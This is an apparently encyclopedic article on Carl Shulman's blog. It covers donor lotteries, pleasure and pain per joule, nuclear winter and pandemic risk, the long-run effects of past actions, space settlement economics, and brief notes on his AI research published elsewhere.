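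The demonstration he announced on the EA Forum that December drew 33. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had taken part in the 2013 conversation on flow-through effects, offered the use of his donor-advised fund. Under the original terms, $1,000 bought a 1% chance of directing $99,000. The remaining $1,000 of the $100,000 would go to a charity of Christiano's choice, to compensate for the risk to his fund. Eighteen people contributed a total of $45,650, in amounts from $100 to $5,050. Before the draw, Christiano changed the rules so that one of them would certainly win that total and could then make a second bet to try to reach $100,000.

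The draw took place on 15 January 2017 and used random digits that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes every minute. The winner was Timothy Telleen-Lawton, who had put in $5,050 and had an 11% chance. No contract bound Christiano or the company that held his fund to follow the winner's wishes. Many of the participants knew Christiano and one another, and they relied on his reputation.

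*The 2024 Giving What We Can Donor Lottery is now open* (Baka, Kuhn and Buonanno, 2024) gives an example. Someone who puts $5,000 into a $100,000 pool has a 5% chance of directing it all, so she still directs $5,000 on average. The lottery's benefit is that it saves research time. Suppose 100 hours of research would let her do 20% more good with any sum. If she gives the $5,000 directly, she works 100 hours for a gain equal to another $1,000 in donations. In the lottery, she does the research only if she wins, and the gain is then equal to $20,000 in donations. Her average gain is still $1,000, but for an average of only five hours' work.

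Some LessWrong readers doubted that a lottery winner could improve on GiveWell, which had several full-time researchers. Christiano replied that GiveWell studied only one kind of charity, mostly health programmes with strong evidence, and that a winner could also use the time to find someone better to defer to. Someone replying under *Donor lotteries aren't worth the effort* added that a donor can gain without extra research. With a 10% chance of ten times the money, she does as much good on average as before but has to choose a charity only one time in ten.

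Another worry is that losers pay for charities they dislike. Suppose ten people each put in $10,000. Each has a 90% chance of losing $10,000 to someone else's choice and a 10% chance of directing $90,000 of other people's money. The expected loss and expected gain are both $9,000, so nobody should expect to make a net transfer to the others' causes. Shulman acknowledged an exception for people who think the other participants would fund something harmful, and would do it more effectively with a larger sum.

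Whether small donors in general should use lotteries is less clear. A commenter on *Why you should give to a donor lottery this giving season* accepted that a lottery is good for the individual donor, but doubted that donations as a whole would go to better places if everyone entered. Many small donors may together find unusual projects that a single winner would miss. Shulman had already advised against lotteries for people who know of a small local opportunity, and pointed out that a donor-advised fund cannot pay for political campaigns or help particular individuals. He suggested that others use lotteries to reach sums of $50,000 to $500,000.

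After the first draw, he and Christiano asked the Centre for Effective Altruism to take over, according to its *Announcing the 2017 donor lottery*. Effective Altruism Funds, which raises money for grants in several cause areas, ran later lotteries. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, then took them on. The largest pool in *Donor Lottery*, a list of past draws, was $2 million, in January 2023. The next was $100,000 because the funder who had guaranteed the larger pools withdrew, for reasons Giving What We Can said were unrelated to the lottery. In January 2025, 21 donors put in $108,577.65 for a chance to direct $200,000.

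That was the last lottery Giving What We Can ran. *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025) announced in April that the organisation would stop running lotteries to concentrate on its pledge. The post counted 16 lotteries since 2018, with $4.7 million in winnings, which seems to include those that Effective Altruism Funds ran. Giving What We Can was in early talks with Effective Altruism Funds and the Centre for Effective Altruism about a new host. When a reader asked in December 2025 whether there would be a lottery that year, Buonanno answered that Giving What We Can would not run one, but that people could organise their own, as they had the first time.

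## The long-run future, existential risk and the near absence of AI

The donor lottery dates from the middle of the blog's life. Shulman began and ended the blog with the far future.

### Pleasure and pain per joule

The first post, *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (24 March 2012), starts from the guess that future computers may run copies of animal nervous systems on far less energy than living tissue uses, and that someone could then design hardware purely to produce pleasure or pain. Hedonium is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and dolorium is the same for pain. Shulman wrote *H* for the units of pleasure that hedonium yields per joule or per computation and *D* for the units of pain that dolorium yields, and he expected the two to be equal by symmetry.

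The answer matters to hedonistic utilitarians, who think that only pleasure and pain count. If *D* were a thousand times *H*, a future with a little dolorium could be terrible overall, even if it contained far more hedonium. If *D* and *H* are equal, the future is good as long as more energy goes into pleasure than pain.

Few people would accept a minute of the worst torture for a minute of the greatest joy, which suggests that the worst pain outweighs the greatest pleasure. Evolution may explain this. A predator can end an animal's chances of having offspring in seconds, while no single meal or mating improves them nearly as much, so animals evolved to respond most strongly to the worst events. This doesn't limit what a designed mind could feel, and engineers might be able to create pleasures far more intense than any we know.

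Vinding (2022), in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the "evolutionary asymmetry objection"*, doubts that pleasure mirrors pain in this way. On one view of motivation, people act mainly to satisfy needs and desires that bother them. The best possible state might then be one in which nothing bothers us, and better engineering could not add pleasures beyond it. But people sometimes enjoy a piece of music without longing for it first, which is some reason to reject this view.

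The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) raised the more basic problem that nobody has defined the units. He compared Shulman's question with asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. We can't say how many joules a unit of pride takes until we know what a unit of pride is. One proposed unit is the smallest difference in pleasure or pain that someone can notice. But it is unclear what this would mean for a fish, and a machine that produced huge numbers of such differences might not suffer especially badly. Knutsson added that even if *H* equals *D*, dolorium might be easier to design and build than hedonium. The same total of pain could also come as a few extreme experiences or as many mild ones.

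Shulman had acknowledged part of the difficulty, writing that measuring pain and pleasure "brings in definitional and normative premises", but he thought the symmetry seemed to hold on evidence such as people's choices and the number of neurons involved. Knutsson asked how such evidence could support the symmetry, since counting the neurons behind a unit of pain still requires defining that unit.

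We could use choices to compare pain with pleasure, calling the two equal if we would only just accept the pain to get the pleasure. But then pain could never matter more than an equal amount of pleasure, because "equal" already includes the moral weighing. That leaves no room for negative-leaning utilitarians, who think pain does matter more. Shulman proposed to distinguish them from traditional utilitarians by how much hedonium each would want in return for some dolorium. Suppose someone wants ten joules' worth of hedonium to make up for one joule's worth of dolorium. Knutsson objected that we can't tell from her answer whether she thinks pain matters ten times as much as pleasure or that a joule produces ten times as much pain.

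Some people who give priority to suffering define intensity as how strong an experience feels, leaving its moral importance open. They can then say that a headache is worse than an equally strong joy is good. But this requires comparing the strength of a headache with that of the joy of a wedding day without relying on their values, and there is no agreed way to do that.

The word "hedonium" has had more influence than the argument. The EA Forum's *Hedonium* credits Shulman with introducing it but cites only his post, and someone else may have used the word earlier. Bostrom used it in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he imagined an AI whose goal is to maximise pleasure. To save computing power, the AI might leave out memory, perception, language and anything else its definition of pleasure does not require. If that definition were slightly wrong, the AI would fill the universe with processes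 that feel nothing. Knutsson's question about units would then have practical consequences, because the AI would produce whatever it counted as a unit of pleasure.

### Nuclear winter and pandemics

In November 2012 Shulman discussed the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, because extinction also prevents all later generations. Philosophers had discussed this at length, but Shulman found almost nothing on how likely a nuclear war is to kill everyone. For *Nuclear winter and human extinction* (2012), he interviewed the climate scientist Luke Oman, who had worked with Alan Robock and Georgiy Stenchikov in 2007 to model how smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cool the Earth.

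In the worst case in their paper, 150 million tonnes of soot enter the atmosphere. Oman estimated the chance that this would leave no survivors at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. His closest comparison was the Toba supervolcano eruption about 70,000 years ago, which humans survived even though it may have changed the climate as much. He also expected smaller effects on southern islands such as New Zealand.

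This is one scientist's informal judgment, but it carries some weight because Oman's research had warned of catastrophe, so he had no obvious reason to play down the danger. People usually suspect researchers in this field of exaggerating the danger. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2021, Shulman said that some people in the military had doubted early work on nuclear winter because Carl Sagan, who publicised it, also campaigned against nuclear weapons. Oman's figure covers only extinction, but a war could also permanently destroy most of humanity's potential if the survivors never rebuilt civilisation.

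In *Envisioning a world immune to global catastrophic biological risks* (2020), one of his last two posts, Shulman wrote that COVID-19 had shown both how vulnerable civilisation still is and how much wealth and technology it has for containing a disease. He argued that some defences would work against any pathogen, so people could put them in place before knowing which one to expect. If these became good and cheap enough, defenders would have a lasting advantage, and biological risk would be part of a temporary "time of perils".

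Reducing an extinction risk is worth much more if the risk is temporary. Suppose the chance of extinction is 0.1% a year. If it stays there forever, humanity lasts 1,000 years on average, and halving the risk for the next century adds only about 50 years. If the risk instead disappears after a century, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving that century, and halving the risk raises the chance to 95%. If survival would then give humanity another million years, halving the risk adds more than 45,000 years on average.

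Shulman's argument covers only biological risks, and other risks could keep the yearly total high. It also depends on governments building and maintaining the defences. He presented the end of the danger as attainable, which is enough to show that a high risk today does not have to mean civilisation will end soon.

### A life saved 10,000 years ago

If people today can affect a very long future, people in the distant past should have been able to affect us. In October 2018 Shulman looked at how much good someone would have done by saving a drowning child 10,000 years ago. He concluded that the rescue would have led to hundreds of additional lives by today. More people produce more goods and ideas, and better technology supports a larger population, which produces still more ideas.

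A simple calculation gives a result of about that size. Suppose 5 million people were alive at the time, and each generation made 25 years' worth of technological progress. One extra person adds a five-millionth of that, which brings all later history forward by about two and a half minutes. The world has therefore had about two and a half more minutes at its present population of 8 billion, which comes to about 40,000 years of life, or more than 500 lifetimes.

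The effect was so large because the population was so small that each person made up a much bigger share of humanity than anyone does now. This increased a rescuer's impact more than ancient poverty reduced it. The timing of the rescue also mattered. When food supply limited the population, an extra survivor partly replaced someone else, but in places with room to grow, the survivor's descendants could multiply for generations.

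Two days later Shulman applied the same reasoning to people who worked on new technology. Ancient societies were small and poor, and they devoted a much smaller share of their resources to innovation. He estimated that someone who contributed to innovation then could have done several orders of magnitude more for later living standards than someone who saved lives or gave direct aid. The advantage grows the further back one goes.

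Shulman compared the first of these posts to Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, which argues that even a short delay in settling space would prevent an enormous number of future lives. He took the history as evidence that the basic logic of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter greatly to what we should do now, had already held in some areas. But he limited this conclusion to certain kinds of effect. Faster growth passes easily from one generation to the next, since it only makes the same developments happen sooner. Changing what a later society values or does is harder, because that kind of influence fades. The example of the ancient rescuer therefore offers little support for trying to improve the character of civilisation thousands of years from now. The case for preventing extinction doesn't have this problem, because extinction is permanent.

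### Space, sunlight and falling costs

Shulman wrote four posts on how large the long-run future might be, given the limits of technology. In the earliest, from October 2018, he asked why people who intend to stay at home would pay to settle other stars. He answered that they could profit from it. A probe that copies itself could build up industry in a new solar system, then send back the results of experiments or computations too large to carry out at home.

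An investor might accept the long wait. A probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light needs about 42 years to reach the nearest star, and its first signal takes another four to return. At 5% interest, the mission must earn about nine times what it cost, plus more for the years spent building. A whole solar system's resources could repay that many times over. The investors would still need to own what the probe built, so Shulman expected the largest returns for patient, long-lived decision-makers with secure property rights or a stable society.

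In May 2020 Shulman examined a failed forecast about space settlement. In *The High Frontier* (1976), the physicist Gerard K. O'Neill described large artificial habitats in orbit and thought it "unlikely" that 30 years would pass without a community in space. In his plan, a government programme costing hundreds of billions of dollars would build mines on the Moon and factories in space, which would pay for themselves by producing solar power.

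Shulman found that O'Neill had radically underestimated launch costs, and probably also the extra cost of making things in space. The benefit was too small to cover either cost. A solar panel in orbit receives two to three times as much sunlight as one on the ground, so the project loses money if the panel costs more than two to three times as much to make, launch and connect. Research on better solar cells would have been a far cheaper way to improve solar power. Launch costs per kilowatt have since fallen by orders of magnitude, which makes the idea more plausible than in 1976, but ground-based industry has also become cheaper and benefits from scale.

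In the next post, Shulman suggested there is no hurry to leave Earth. Covering the Earth with solar panels as efficient as the best laboratory cells would provide about a thousand times as much energy as civilisation uses now, and over a hundred times what all life on land produces. In good locations, an efficient panel takes less than a year to generate the energy used to make it. If all the energy went into making more panels, and nothing else limited production, the supply could double every year and grow a thousandfold in ten. In practice, limits on materials, labour and land would slow this growth, and ocean platforms and cloudy regions would cost more to use.

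Shulman then asked whether civilisation might get stuck, with too few resources to make the breakthroughs that would bring in more. He used experience curves, in which a product's cost falls by about the same percentage each time the total amount ever made doubles. He concluded that, given the Earth's energy and the time available if we avoid catastrophe, these cost reductions would be more than enough for us to settle the rest of the solar system. This would allow the economy to grow another billionfold and pay for journeys to other stars.

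The main weakness is that small errors in the rate compound. A billionfold increase is about 30 doublings. If each doubling cuts costs by 20%, the final cost is about 1/800 of the original, but at 10% it is about 1/24. Experience curves forecast fairly well compared with other statistical methods, but nobody has tested them over anything like this range, and Shulman acknowledged that their errors grow with distance. Falling costs may also cause people to make more of a product, in addition to greater production lowering costs.

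His conclusion only requires costs to fall far enough at some point in a very long time, so it needs less precision than a price forecast. Physical limits might still prevent that, but living things show that some large improvements are possible. Brains use much less energy to compute than our machines do, and algae take less time than solar panels to collect as much energy as went into producing them.

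### AI in other venues

None of the 45 titles from 2012 to 2019 in the *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* is about AI, nor is any of the five from 2020. AI does come up within the posts, however. The first post is about computers that feel pleasure, and in the solar post Shulman wrote that advanced robotics and AI might eventually let energy production grow extremely fast. He does not appear to have explained why he didn't devote a post to AI.

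Shulman was working on the subject of AI. The timeline lists eight papers from 2009 and 2010 on AI and the emulation of human brains, including three that the Singularity Institute published. In one, he discussed arms control between countries racing to build intelligent machines. In another, he and Joshua Fox argued that a superintelligent machine would not necessarily be benevolent.

He continued this work in other venues after he started the blog. In 2012 he and Bostrom published a paper in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* on whether evolution shows that engineers can create human-level intelligence. We would observe that evolution had produced such intelligence even if this were extremely rare, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to ask the question. Evolution's success without foresight is therefore less encouraging than it seems. That December, in the same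 week as his post on breeding happier livestock, he gave a conference talk on whether people could use untrustworthy brain emulations to make trustworthy ones. Bostrom later cited the talk in *Superintelligence*.

"Racing to the precipice", which he wrote with Stuart Armstrong and Bostrom, appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in May 2016, two months after the donor lottery post. It models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, where each team can go faster by taking fewer safety precautions. More teams and greater hostility between them can make disaster more likely. Better information about the teams' capabilities can too, since a team that knows it is behind has more reason to take risks.

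Shulman's views on AI reached a wider audience after the blog went quiet. *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, the transcript of an online discussion from late 2021, includes an argument about why other animals did not evolve human-level intelligence. Shulman cited claims that the correlation between intelligence and job success is 0.6 or more for scientists and doctors but about 0.2 for simple manual work. He presumed that it would be lower still for animals without hands, such as whales. If so, larger brains may have made animals more intelligent without helping them enough to outweigh the drawbacks. The lack of other highly intelligent species would then be weaker evidence against larger AI systems being more capable.

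Shulman spoke at far greater length in a June 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. The first of its two episodes runs for more than two hours and begins with the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research and so produces still better AI. They went on to discuss primate evolution, forecasts of AI progress and ways AI systems might take over. The 80,000 Hours podcast released two episodes with him in 2024 on the economy, national security and government after human-level AI.

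Before those episodes, he wrote online that public fear would probably not stop AI. He expected leaders to go ahead if their experts told them that AI would greatly improve the economy and that falling behind would let rivals disarm their military. He therefore thought the experts' views mattered more than the public's.
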